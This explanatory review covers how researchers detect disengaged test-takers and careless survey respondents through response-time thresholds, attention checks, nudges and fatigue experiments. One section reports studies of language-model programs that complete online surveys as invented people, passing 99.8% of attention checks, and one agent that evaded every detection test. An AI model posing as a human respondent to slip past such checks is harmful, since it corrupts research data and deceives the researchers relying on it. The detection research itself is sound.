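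The pupils took the memory and reasoning tests in the same session, so those who weren't trying might have done badly on everything. But these tests came first, and very few pupils guessed on the first science items, so this explanation is less likely. A limitation more relevant to unchanged verdicts is that the model assumes guessing persists or increases once it has begun, so it can't show whether some pupils stopped trying for a while and then recovered.

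Disengaged pupils tend to be weaker, so removing them makes the average of those who remain too high. But keeping their guesses makes some groups look weaker than they are. Welling, Zink and Gnambs cite an analysis of PISA in which boys guessed more than girls of the same ability. Correcting for this shifted the gap in boys' favour by up to 36% of a standard deviation in mathematics and 40% in science. An organiser who discards quick verdicts should therefore check whether they come more from some groups than others.

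### How often a threshold is wrong

In real data, nobody knows for certain which responses were guesses, so Holopainen and colleagues simulated the data. They generated responses to single items from 500 or 2,500 people, of whom 5% or 10% guessed. Serious answers typically took 1.8 seconds. Guesses typically took either 0.09 seconds, as if the person had not looked at the item, or 0.67 seconds, as if they had glanced at it first. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the items, the number of options and the accuracy of the guesses, and simulated each of the 4,320 resulting combinations 100 times.

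They compared five automatic ways of setting a threshold. The mixed lognormal method fits two overlapping curves to the response times and puts the threshold in the dip between their peaks. The quantile method uses the same curves but puts the threshold where missed guesses and false alarms should be equal in number. The cumulative proportion method puts it at the response time where overall accuracy rises above chance. The table shows the average number of responses that each of these three methods misclassified, and the number that the best possible threshold would have misclassified.

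| Simulated guesses | Best possible threshold | Mixed lognormal | Quantile | Cumulative proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of responses, 0.09 s | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 10% of responses, 0.09 s | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 5% of responses, 0.67 s | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% of responses, 0.67 s | 6.0% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 7.8% |

The other two methods often failed to find any threshold. One of them, an automated search for the dip between two humps, found one in only 36% of the data sets.

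Even an organiser who flagged nobody would have an error rate of only 5% or 10%, and in the third row the quantile method did no better than that. In the last row, 100 of 1,000 responses were guesses. The mixed lognormal method caught about 33 of them and wrongly flagged about 1 serious answer. The quantile method caught 54 but also flagged 45 serious answers.

A flag from the quantile method was about 11 times as common among guesses as among serious answers, which is the same kind of likelihood ratio as in the lawyer example. For the mixed lognormal method, the ratio was in the hundreds, so a flag was very strong evidence of a guess. The absence of a flag was weak evidence of a serious answer, because it lowered the chance of a guess from 10% to just 7%.

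Some of these misses come from the way the researchers built the simulation. When guesses typically took 0.67 seconds, about a quarter of them took longer than a typical serious answer, and Holopainen and colleagues acknowledge that such responses may not count as rapid. The researchers based the simulated times on a vocabulary test, so the times are much shorter than those on most school tests. They did not include the 10% rule, so the study doesn't show how often that rule goes wrong.

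The choice of method also matters when everyone is trying. In simulations without any guessing, the cumulative proportion method set a plausible-looking threshold in 13.6% of data sets, while the others almost never did. This happened mostly on items of medium or high difficulty, where able people answered quickly and slower people were often wrong. An organiser who relied on that method alone could wrongly conclude that people weren't trying.

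Results from real people suggest higher error rates. In an earlier study of a vocabulary test, the same researchers measured each participant's basic reaction time in a separate task and treated responses at about that speed as guesses. The various methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of responses by this standard. The standard could detect only people who clicked without thinking, so it missed those who looked briefly and gave up.

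### Slow disengagement and quick knowledge

Better time thresholds can't catch every disengaged student, because some are slow. A student who looks out of the window for a minute and then clicks at random will exceed any minimum time. A threshold may also wrongly flag an able student who recognises the answer in two seconds, but this mistake is easier to avoid. Arslan and Finn flagged a response only if it was both too fast and wrong, which spares the able student but misses lucky guesses.

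Supervision affects both the fast and the slow kind of disengagement. Deribo and colleagues studied students who took a computer skills test either in a supervised group or alone online. Before looking for rapid guesses, they removed students who had left the whole test blank, dropped out or done nothing for more than 313 seconds. This excluded 420 of the 4,906 unsupervised students but only 1 of the 624 supervised ones. Some of the excluded students may have been interrupted, and we can't tell from a long pause whether someone was thinking or absent.

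Welling, Gnambs and Carstensen (2023), in *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items*, tried to detect disengagement better by combining response time with computer records of whether people went back to the text, returned to an item later or changed their answer. They used data from 1,932 adults, most of them in their twenties, who took a German reading test online without supervision. The analysis covered 14 items, each with four options.

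Their model doesn't use a fixed threshold. It gives every response a probability π of being engaged and combines two ways of being right:

probability of a correct answer = π × probability given ability and difficulty + (1 − π) × ¼

If someone has an 80% chance of answering correctly with effort and π is 0.5, their overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 52.5%. The model estimates π from response time and the other traces, and allows for differences between items and between people.

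The responses the model classified as disengaged took 14 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for engaged ones, and only 19% were correct, compared with 60%. Since people spent about 28 seconds on a typical item, the 10% rule would have set a threshold under 3 seconds and missed most of these responses. If the model is right, much disengagement looks like half-hearted work rather than instant clicking.

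Adding the extra traces made no visible difference to which responses the model classified as disengaged or to its estimates of reading ability. Two of four statistical comparisons favoured the model with the traces, but a stricter one favoured the model with time alone. People changed their answers or returned to items too rarely for these traces to be useful. Going back to the text was more common among engaged responses (34% against 26%), as the researchers had expected. But among responses that took equally long, those with a return to the text were more likely to be disengaged, perhaps because some people clicked back and forth aimlessly.

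There are also reasons to doubt the model's classifications. On one item, it gave the average response only a 43.5% chance of being engaged, although 56% of people had gone back to the text to answer it, and most of them were probably trying. Only a third answered the item correctly, so a tempting wrong option may have made careful readers look like guessers. People's estimated tendency to engage also correlated perfectly with their estimated reading ability. The researchers advise caution about this result, but it suggests that the model could not distinguish people who were unwilling to read carefully from those who were unable to.

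### Reminding students to try

If students guess because they have stopped trying, a reminder should get some of them to try again and improve their answers. Arslan and Finn tested this with 800 eighth-graders in the United States who took a mathematics test in class. One group received no special message. Another read an instruction before the test to give their best effort. In the third group, a message the researchers call a nudge appeared whenever a student's first answer to an item was wrong and faster than the threshold. It said that the student might not have given her best effort, asked whether she had, and let her return to the item.

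The nudges reduced disengaged responses, but the general instruction did not. In the second half of the test, average response-time effort was 0.888 with nudges, 0.857 without any message and 0.854 with the instruction. The odds of a disengaged response were 1.44 times as high without any message as with nudges. Test scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

An earlier trial with university students had a similar outcome. They received a warning after three rapid guesses in a row and a sterner one if they did it again. The second warning used their names and mentioned a possible make-up session. Their response-time effort rose significantly, but their total scores rose only slightly, and not significantly.

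Arslan and Finn think that many students guessed because they knew they couldn't solve the item. Students with poor mathematics grades gave far more disengaged responses than those with good grades. After about three-quarters of the 512 nudge messages, students said they had done their best. In a survey after the test, 55% of the nudged group agreed that the messages came whenever they did not know the answer. If so, the quick guesses did little to lower scores, because the students would not have answered correctly with more time.

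The scores alone don't establish that, since the nudges changed few responses. Response-time effort rose by roughly half an extra effortful answer per student over the 26 items analyzed. Even if all of those answers had been right, the average score would have risen by only about half a point. With around 265 students per group, the study could easily have missed a score gain that small. A student could also raise her measured effort just by waiting a few seconds before clicking.

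Accuracy on the items students returned to would be a better test than the total score. Students chose to go back after 43% of the nudges, and on at least 115 of those 221 occasions they interacted with the answer field, which is evidence that some of them could still respond to a prompt. The messages seem to have made no difference to four other students, who received about 14 nudges each. The three whose grades are known had an A, a D and an F, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of these cases.

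For future studies, Arslan and Finn suggest adding a third button, labeled "I knew that I didn't know the answer", next to the two about effort. It would serve much the same purpose as the "don't know" button in Ackerman's experiments.

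## Survey respondents who stop reading the questions

An opinion survey has no correct answers, so researchers can't test whether fast responses are no more accurate than guesses. If someone ticks "agree" next to "I enjoy my work" without reading it, her answer looks the same as that of someone who thought about it for ten seconds and agreed. If she ticks "agree" forty times in a row, she may even seem to have unusually firm opinions.

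Psychologists call it careless responding when people answer a question without reading it or taking it in. It is the extreme end of the satisficing that Krosnick described. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) cite estimates that between 3% and 46% of respondents respond carelessly, depending on the sample and the detection method, and that 8% to 12% is typical.

### How researchers look for careless answers

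The most direct method is the instructed-response item, an instruction to tick a particular option, placed among the ordinary statements. Ertuna and colleagues included one in a paper questionnaire they gave to 1,112 education students in Türkiye during class. After answering some questions about themselves, the students rated statements about sustainable development from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 26th item in this list was an instruction to choose "Neutral", and 126 students (11.3%) chose something else.

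If those students had picked among the four wrong options at random, about 63 would have disagreed with the line. Only 4 did, while the other 122 agreed or strongly agreed. Most of them had probably fallen into a habit of agreeing.

A bogus item works similarly, but makes an absurd claim instead of giving an instruction. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "All my friends are aliens".

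An instructional manipulation check is harder to pass. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced it in *Instructional manipulation checks* to find participants who don't follow instructions. Kung et al. (2018) describe such checks as elaborate, with the crucial cue hidden inside a long instruction. To invent an example, a paragraph about how people choose their newspapers might end by asking the reader to ignore the question below and click on the heading. The question is "Which of these papers do you read?", followed by a list, so a person who skims the paragraph will answer it. The check therefore also catches the many conscientious people who read every question but skip the instructions.

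Researchers can also look for careless answers afterwards, without planting a check in the survey, for example by measuring each respondent's longest run of identical answers. Among the Turkish students who failed the check, the longest run averaged 15.2 answers out of 65. Among those who passed, it still averaged 9.3, perhaps because students who care about the environment sincerely agree with most statements in favour of protecting it.

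Another way to detect these respondents is to look for contradictions in their answers. Many questionnaires contain reversed items, which state the opposite of the others. A person who agrees with both "I enjoy my work" and "I dread going to work" has probably not read one of them. Researchers can also check whether a person's answers to the odd-numbered items on a topic roughly match their answers to the even-numbered ones.

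Each method misses people whom another would find. Counting runs of identical answers rarely catches someone who ticks boxes at random, and comparing odd and even answers misses someone who ticks the same box throughout, unless the questionnaire has reversed items. This makes it hard to say which method is best. In 2020, Goldammer and colleagues told participants to answer carelessly and concluded that counting runs was ineffective. Wiernik objects that the instructions encouraged only random answers, so the data lacked the repetitive answers that run counts are meant to find.

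### Carelessness within one questionnaire

Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021) report in *Will the questions ever end?* that people become more careless as they fill in a questionnaire. Ulitzsch and colleagues cite earlier findings that respondents are more likely to answer at random towards the middle or end of a long questionnaire, while their answers at the beginning are probably valid. An organiser who deletes all the answers of someone who fails a late check is therefore probably discarding good answers too.

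Both fatigue and disengagement could produce this increase, but fatigue is a poor explanation for the result in Türkiye. The booklet took about 15 minutes, so the students had been answering for perhaps six or seven minutes when they reached the instruction to choose "Neutral", and few adults are exhausted by then. More likely, one student in nine had lost interest or had never had much.

Ertuna and colleagues used only one check, so they couldn't measure whether carelessness increased. But when they removed the 126 students who had failed it, the correlation between the statement right after the check and the rest of the scale rose by 0.37, more than for any other statement. They tentatively suggest that students who had missed the instruction were still not reading one line later. However, the statements with the next largest rises were the third and fourth in the list, far from the check.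 Every student saw the statements in the same order, so the wording of these three may matter more than their position.

### When careless answers raise consistency

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by how well the answers to related questions agree, and they usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items, it is

α = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

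If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total scores spread out widely and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is near 0.

Suppose five people rate three statements about their jobs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first four read the statements, but the fifth, Eve, answers without reading them.

| Person | "I enjoy my work" | "My work interests me" | "I look forward to work" | Total |
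|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Eve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Without Eve, the item variances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the variance of the totals is 4, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.75. With Eve, who ignored the questions, alpha rises to 0.91 and the questionnaire seems more reliable, because her three answers are identical and far from everyone else's.

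If the third statement is "I dread going to work" instead, the organiser subtracts each answer to it from 6, so that a high score still means a happy worker. The first four people read the new wording and adjust their answers, so their scores stay the same. Eve ticks 5 again, which the organiser converts to 1. Her total falls to 11, and alpha for all five people drops to 0.13.

The results from Türkiye fit the second version of the example. The scale had three parts, and two of them contained reversed items.

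| Part of the scale | Reversed items | Alpha, all 1,112 students | Alpha, the 986 who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 of 13 | 0.697 | 0.770 |
| Environment | 3 of 14 | 0.784 | 0.843 |
| Society | 0 of 9 | 0.843 | 0.838 |

Careless answers lowered consistency in the two parts with reversed items. In the third part, the difference was only 0.005, which is too small to show that carelessness raised consistency.

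Better evidence for an increase comes from Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*. They surveyed university students and paid online respondents, randomly assigning them to formats meant to differ in difficulty. Difficulty and motivation both affected how much people satisficed. Satisficing in the first part of the survey was associated with higher internal consistency in the second part, and with higher convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same thing agreed more closely. An organiser who looked only at these two results would have concluded that satisficing improved the data.

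But discriminant validity got worse, meaning that measures of different things became harder to tell apart. Someone like Eve, who ticks 5 for every statement about her job, will probably also tick 5 for every statement about her neighbours, which makes the two topics seem related. Hamby and Taylor compared satisficing in one part of the survey with answers in another, so they weren't counting the same repetitive answers twice. But they couldn't randomly assign people to satisfice, so those who did may also have differed in other ways.

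Carelessness can therefore push consistency in either direction. Random answers tend to lower it, as SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025) notes. Identical answers tend to raise it if all the items point the same way, and to lower it if some are reversed. The effect on averages varies too. In an example from SIOP, most attentive workers are satisfied with their jobs, and careless ones lower the average towards the middle of the scale. In Türkiye, careless students mostly agreed with everything. Removing them barely changed the average scores, but it raised the number of significant differences between year groups from two to four.

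The same problem arises with repeated verdicts. If the lawyer gives every memo 4 out of 5, she will agree perfectly with herself when she grades them again next month. An organiser could test for this by including a few memos that deserve very different grades, which would serve the same purpose as reversed items.

### When daily reports stop varying

Some studies ask people the same questions several times a day for weeks, usually on their phones. Suppose a patient in one of these studies rates her mood from 0 to 10. Her ratings range from 2 to 8 in the first week, but by the fourth week they are all 5 or 6. Her doctor might conclude that the treatment has steadied her mood, but she may have found that 5 is a quick answer that nobody asks her to explain.

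*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence on how people's answers change over repeated surveys. In one study, daily reports of mood and stress became less variable and less complex over time. In another, interviews at the end of many months of participation found that people had coped with the burden by answering quickly and that their answers had become more neutral. In a third, people received 49 short questionnaires over a week, and the share of extremely fast responses rose from 3% to 8%.

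People also speed up with practice, which is harmless. In data from Stone and colleagues, 706 American adults completed 22,531 questionnaires, about 32 each. Their response times fell by 32% over a week, mostly within the first nine questionnaires. People learn quickly where the options are and what the questions mean, so a steep early drop that levels off looks like practice. Boredom would presumably take longer to build up. Extremely fast responses alone could hardly explain a drop of that size. If their share rose by five percentage points, as in the week-long study, the average would fall by only about 5%, even if the extra ones took no time.

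Reports can also change while the person still reads and considers each question. People often report more distress at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason, so the patient's first week may have been the unusual one. The meaning of a question can also shift. In research on an anxiety questionnaire, people who had seen the items repeatedly applied a higher standard before calling themselves anxious. A woman who has recently given birth may rate a headache lower than she used to because her idea of severe pain has changed.

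To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on the person's own report. Such records exist for some behaviour. In a study of adolescents, reported time on social media correlated less strongly with actual time as the study went on, as one would expect if they were answering more carelessly. Moods and pain leave no comparable record, and Stone and colleagues conclude that most studies can't distinguish a real change from a change in reporting. They chose their examples to show that these problems can occur and don't claim that most studies have them, so how often they occur is still unknown.

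How often people have to answer may matter. Kraemer and colleagues found no consistent rise in satisficing when people answered the same questions every month, but Stone and colleagues suspect that distortions are more likely when questionnaires are only hours apart.

The doctor could still learn something from the ratings themselves. Even if the patient's mood has settled, it should drop on the day her father goes into hospital, so a rating of 5 that day would be a warning sign, though not proof. The doctor could also check whether she still answers different questions differently. If her ratings for mood, pain and sleep all end up at 5, she has probably stopped reading, because recovery is unlikely to bring three separate things to the same number.

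### Failing a check, and passing one

Attentive respondents sometimes fail attention checks too. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 respondents tick boxes at random, and the other 900 read properly but overlook 5% of the checks. On a check with five options, 80 of the random respondents and 45 of the attentive ones fail, so more than a third of those who fail are attentive. If the organiser excludes only people who fail two checks, the expected exclusions are 64 random respondents and about 2 attentive ones, provided that the lapses are independent.

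Failed attention checks may not be independent, because some people fail for reasons that persist from one check to the next. Ulitzsch and colleagues mention a study in which some respondents gave the wrong answer even after reading the check aloud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. A person with poor English may fail every check despite trying hard.

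It is also unclear whether failing an attention check reflects low motivation. Olamijuwon (2021) reviews the evidence in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that participants who failed a check spent less time on the study, but they found no link between failing and self-reported motivation, which they attributed to their small student sample. Another analysis in the review found failure rates from 5% to 45%. The range is so wide that the failure rate probably depends a good deal on how hard the check is to notice.

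A passed check is even weaker evidence. A person who ticks boxes at random has a 20% chance of passing a check with five options. In Türkiye, the correct answer to the check was "Neutral", so a student who ticked "Neutral" all the way down the page would have passed. If the correct answer had been "Agree", that student would have failed, but the check would have missed 63 of the 126 students it caught, because they ticked "Agree" out of habit.

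Ertuna and colleagues also tried a broader definition of carelessness that included students with very long runs of the same answer or very inconsistent answers. This added 29 students who had passed the check. Most results hardly changed, but some did. For example, removing careless students slightly strengthened the correlation between the scale and a measure of social responsibility under the narrow definition, but not under the broad one.

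Even a person who passes an attention check because she read it has shown only that she can follow a simple instruction. If a line in the middle of the AI-drafted memo told the lawyer to tick box B, and she did, the organiser would know that she had reached that line, but not whether she had looked up any citations. To find that out, he would have to plant a false citation, a known-answer item that takes work to spot.

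Organisers might add more checks, but these can affect the people they are meant to measure. Ulitzsch and colleagues warn that too many may confuse attentive respondents. Olamijuwon lists further worries from the literature, including that people may feel watched or distrusted, drop out, give more socially acceptable answers or deliberate more than they otherwise would. Extra deliberation is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people normally answer. Olamijuwon also cites two more recent studies in which instructed-response items didn't change how people answered later questions. On balance, a few simple instructions seem safe, and the evidence for harm from long or frequent checks is mixed. One common recommendation is to leave 50 to 100 items between checks.

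Excluding everyone who fails can also change who is left in the sample. In Türkiye, the odds of failing were about eight times as high for future special education teachers as for future science teachers. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 35), but excluding everyone who failed would have removed disproportionately many special education students.

### AI systems that pass the checks

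Researchers designed attention checks to separate people who read the questions from people who don't. An AI system processes every line of text on the page, so it should pass them easily. Westwood (2025) tested this in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in *PNAS*. He built a program that uses a language model, here OpenAI's o4-mini, to complete surveys on its own as an invented person.

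The program took 20 different attention checks 300 times each, with a new invented person every time. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%, and none on 18 of the 20 checks. Its answers were also consistent on a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, with an alpha of 0.99, and it handled reversed items correctly. The full scale had an alpha of 0.92 among the students in Türkiye who passed the check. The program's consistency was lower on some other scales, and as low as 0.49 on a measure of people's desire for chaos, where it never agreed with two of the statements.

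Westwood showed what such a program can do, but not how many respondents in real surveys are programs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say he overstated his case and conflated distinct risks. *PNAS* rejected their reply, and they published it themselves. They have an interest in the answer, since one of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

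Prolific also tested its own software for detecting AI. The software identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With so few people in the test, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 2%.

The best independent estimate comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because hardly any agents failed them, and others because more than 16% of the people did. Without the in-person group, the researchers might have mistaken those people for machines. The five tests that worked relied on differences in how people and machines complete a survey,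 such as how they type. None of the five was an ordinary attention check, which checks whether the respondent has read the text.

Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person and every AI agent that had only simple instructions. Zhang and colleagues then ran the tests on seven online survey platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, escaped detection every time. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

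Respondents who failed the tests found it more acceptable to use AI to complete surveys, with an average rating of 2.47 compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI responses can distort a survey's results, but people who cheat with AI would presumably also find it acceptable. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers, so the failure rates are not a direct count of machines.

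The tests may also miss people who use AI for only part of a survey. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Some may have known what they thought and wanted help putting it into words. Others may have pasted in the question without reading it, and their answers would still be fluent and relevant.

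## Laboratory tasks that raise the reward after hours of work

Arslan and Finn's nudges changed too few answers to show how well the students could have done if they had all tried. Psychologists who study mental fatigue use a stronger prompt, which is money. They give participants a demanding task for an hour or two, until the participants slow down or make more mistakes, and then offer to pay them for doing well. If participants then do as well as they did at the start, they must still have been able to.

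In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) gave people an n-back task for two hours. The person watches a sequence of items and says whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. If *n* is 2 and the sequence is T, K, T, the second T is a match. The task remains demanding because the person has to update their memory with every item.

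As the two hours went on, participants performed worse, their pupils became smaller, and their P3 shrank. The P3 is a wave in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 300 milliseconds after an event and tends to be larger when the person is paying attention to the event. When the researchers raised the rewards, all three measures went back up.

When a reward restores some of the lost performance, researchers usually infer that people had been withholding it, and so attribute that part of the loss to disengagement. A loss that remains when people want to do well again points to reduced ability, and so to fatigue. In his doctoral thesis, *Conquering fatigue*, Hopstaken (2016) treats the recovery as strong evidence against the older theory that mental work drains a limited resource, since an offer of money could hardly restore a resource that had run out.

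In a later experiment by Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues, reported in *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue*, a reward restored performance even though participants still said they were highly fatigued. A reviewer who says she is exhausted may therefore still be able to do good work, at least for a while.

Pupil size is harder to interpret. In another experiment with the same design, *The window of my eyes* (2015), the brief widening of the pupil after each stimulus became smaller and a reward restored it, but baseline pupil size did not fall. Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, interpret a smaller baseline pupil as a sign of greater engagement, so they count the shrinking pupils in the first experiment as evidence against disengagement.

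### Faster or more accurate

*Mental Fatigue, Motivation and Action Monitoring* (Boksem, Meijman and Lorist, 2006) found a less complete recovery. Its 19 participants had to respond to an H with the left hand and an S with the right. The letter appeared to the left or right of the centre, so on half the trials its position favoured the wrong hand. An arrow shown beforehand indicated which hand to use, but was wrong 20% of the time.

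Participants handed in their watches, did not know how long the session would last and had no breaks. After two hours, a message told them that the researchers would now compare their performance with others' and that the best performers would receive an extra €25.

Boksem, Wester and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with a more specific incentive. The 24 participants, all women, had to respond to the middle letter in a row of five and ignore the others. In the last 20 minutes, they gained 10 points for a correct response, lost 20 for an error and gained nothing for a slow response. The ten with the most points would receive €20.

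| Task | Measure | First 20 minutes | Last 20 minutes before the reward | 20 minutes with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the left or right | Response time | 457 ms | 485 ms | 463 ms |
| | Errors | 9.2% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| Middle letter of five | Response time | 464 ms | 514 ms | 469 ms |
| | Errors | 6.4% | 9.4% | 7.1% |

In the first experiment, the reward brought back most of the lost speed but almost none of the lost accuracy. In the second, people recovered most of their lost speed and accuracy.

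No participant in the first experiment improved in both speed and accuracy. Boksem and his colleagues divided the participants into ten who had mainly become faster and nine who had mainly become more accurate. Sorting people this way guarantees that the groups differ in speed and accuracy, but they also differed in brain activity. An electrical signal that follows errors had shrunk from 9.5 to 3.5 microvolts over the two hours, and it grew again only in the accuracy group. A signal that builds up while people prepare to respond grew again only in the speed group.

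The researchers concluded that fatigue has a strong motivational component but is more than a lack of motivation, since tired people who wanted to do well could restore only their speed or their accuracy, at the expense of the other. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because fresh people also trade speed against accuracy, and tired people in the second experiment improved both. Perhaps the points gave them a clearer reason to do so, or perhaps the task made it easier. In an unpublished follow-up to the first experiment, the researchers rewarded accuracy more than speed, and all the tired participants chose to become more accurate, so at least part of the apparent limit is a choice.

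People can also make this trade without a reward. In *Impaired Control and Reduced ACC Activity During Mental Fatigue*, an earlier experiment in the same series, participants became slower over two hours but no less accurate. The researchers suggest the participants took more time to make up for being tired. An organiser who looked only at errors would have found no sign of fatigue.

An organiser also can't rely on how people react to their own mistakes. People normally slow down for a moment after an error. In the first of the two reward experiments, this slowing disappeared as people tired and returned when the reward was raised. In the second, it stayed the same throughout, even though people made more errors.

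### A recovery that doesn't last

Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, measured performance in ten-minute blocks, so they could see whether the effect of a reward lasted. Their 21 participants saw a line every two seconds. One line in five was shorter than the rest, and participants had to respond only to the short ones. The researchers had adjusted the length of the short lines so that each person would detect about 80% of them. After an hour, participants learned that they could earn €30 by outperforming at least 65% of the others in the last 20 minutes.

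Reteig and colleagues measured how well people could tell the short lines from the long ones on a scale from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The average score fell by 0.053 over the first hour. In the ten minutes after the offer, it rose by 0.024, recovering a little under half the loss. In the final ten minutes, it fell to 0.062 below its starting level, the lowest point of the session.

People did briefly get better at the task. They detected about 8 percentage points more of the short lines, and their false alarms did not increase. If they had only become more willing to press the button, they would also have responded to more of the long lines.

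The later decline is harder to explain. Reteig and colleagues attribute it to a limit on attention that motivation can't fully overcome, because people rated themselves about as motivated at the end as at the start. But on a seven-point scale, their ratings fell by 1.5 points in the first hour, rose by 2.1 after the offer, and then fell again by about 1.3. The final rating was 0.8 points below the first. That difference was not statistically significant, but the data from 21 people hardly favoured "no difference" (a Bayes factor of 1.09, where 1 means no evidence either way). Some people may have lost interest again.

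The prize could explain why, since only about a third of the participants could win it, and someone who thought she was doing badly had little reason to keep trying. A decline in performance that persists when a reward is offered is evidence of reduced ability only if the participant finds the reward worth the effort.

It's also possible that the money was not what helped. In these experiments, everyone who read the message also got the offer, so nobody knows how much people would have improved from a short interruption and some unexpected news alone. A group that read an equally long message about something else would have shown this.

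### What a reward does to people who are still fresh

Gergelyfi and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem, which is that experiments with a late reward compare fresh people who have no bonus with tired people who have one. A return to the starting level of performance therefore doesn't show that people are as able as they were at the start.

Suppose reviewers get 90% of known-answer items right when they are fresh and 80% after three hours, and a bonus brings them back to 90%. This is a full recovery only if the same bonus would not also have raised their fresh score. If it would have raised that score to 96%, tired reviewers with the bonus are still 6 points worse than fresh reviewers with the bonus. Assuming the bonus brings out everyone's best effort, 6 points of the original 10-point drop come from reduced ability and 4 from reduced effort.

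To make this comparison, Gergelyfi and colleagues varied the reward from the start. Their 18 participants, all regular Sudoku players, solved puzzles for two hours in four blocks. Before the first block and after each one, they did a short memory task. For example, they saw seven of the numbers from 1 to 8 in random order and had to name the missing one. A correct answer earned 1, 10 or 50 points, which the researchers later converted into money.

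People were more accurate when the reward was 50 points. Their accuracy rose at first, presumably with practice, then declined, and higher rewards did not make up for the decline. Brain activity, pupil size and skin conductance responded more strongly to larger rewards, and these responses were about as strong at the end as at the beginning, so people apparently still cared about the points. They also became faster at a simple task, pressing a button when a triangle appeared. Gergelyfi and colleagues conclude that mental fatigue comes from less efficient or less available mental resources, the opposite of Hopstaken's view.

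Their evidence has weaknesses too. The decline in accuracy was small and barely statistically significant. When the reward was 1 point, the instructions suggested that people "save your energy", so this advice may explain some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the money. Participants also enjoyed the session less by the end, though their reported effort held up.

The two groups may have studied different states. Hopstaken and colleagues kept people at one repetitive task, which would bore almost anyone. Gergelyfi and colleagues tried to avoid boredom by choosing a puzzle that their participants liked and measuring fatigue with a separate task. If the states did differ, a late bonus should help more with dull, near-identical memos than with difficult ones that the lawyer finds interesting. An organiser could test which situation applies by offering the bonus to some reviewers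 at the start of a session and to others at the end.

How tired people felt did not help predict their accuracy. If anything, those whose reported fatigue rose most tended to maintain their accuracy better (correlation 0.45, p = 0.059). They may have been tired because they had kept trying.

### The drift-diffusion model

Boksem's participants could respond faster by accepting more errors, so neither their speed nor their accuracy alone shows what had changed. The drift-diffusion model uses both, and describes a choice between two answers as a gradual collection of evidence. The evidence is noisy, but on average its running total moves towards the correct answer at a rate *v*. The person answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer, set a distance *a* apart. A high *v* means she takes in evidence quickly, and a high *a* means she is cautious and wants a lot of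 it.

If the noise is set to 1 and she starts halfway between the boundaries, then

share of correct answers = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*va*))

mean decision time = (*a* ÷ 2*v*) × tanh(*va* ÷ 2)

With *v* = 1 and *a* = 2, she is right 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)) = 88% of the time, and she takes 1 × tanh(1) = 0.76 seconds on average. The table compares this with four ways she might change.

| Situation | *v* | *a* | Correct | Mean decision time |
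|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Takes in evidence faster | 1.5 | 2 | 95% | 0.60 s |
| Less cautious | 1 | 1.73 | 85% | 0.60 s |
| Takes in evidence more slowly | 0.8 | 2 | 83% | 0.83 s |
| Takes it in more slowly but compensates | 0.8 | 2.5 | 88% | 1.19 s |

The second and third rows have the same decision time. If an organiser sees only that a reviewer has sped up from 0.76 to 0.60 seconds, he can't tell whether she has become more skilled or less careful. He also needs her accuracy on items with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 88% to 85% by accuracy alone, he would need about 1,850 such decisions before the change and as many after it.

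In the last row, a tired person is as accurate as when she was fresh because she collects more evidence before answering, but she takes over 50% longer. If a reward had led her to do this, an organiser who looked only at accuracy would conclude that she had fully recovered.

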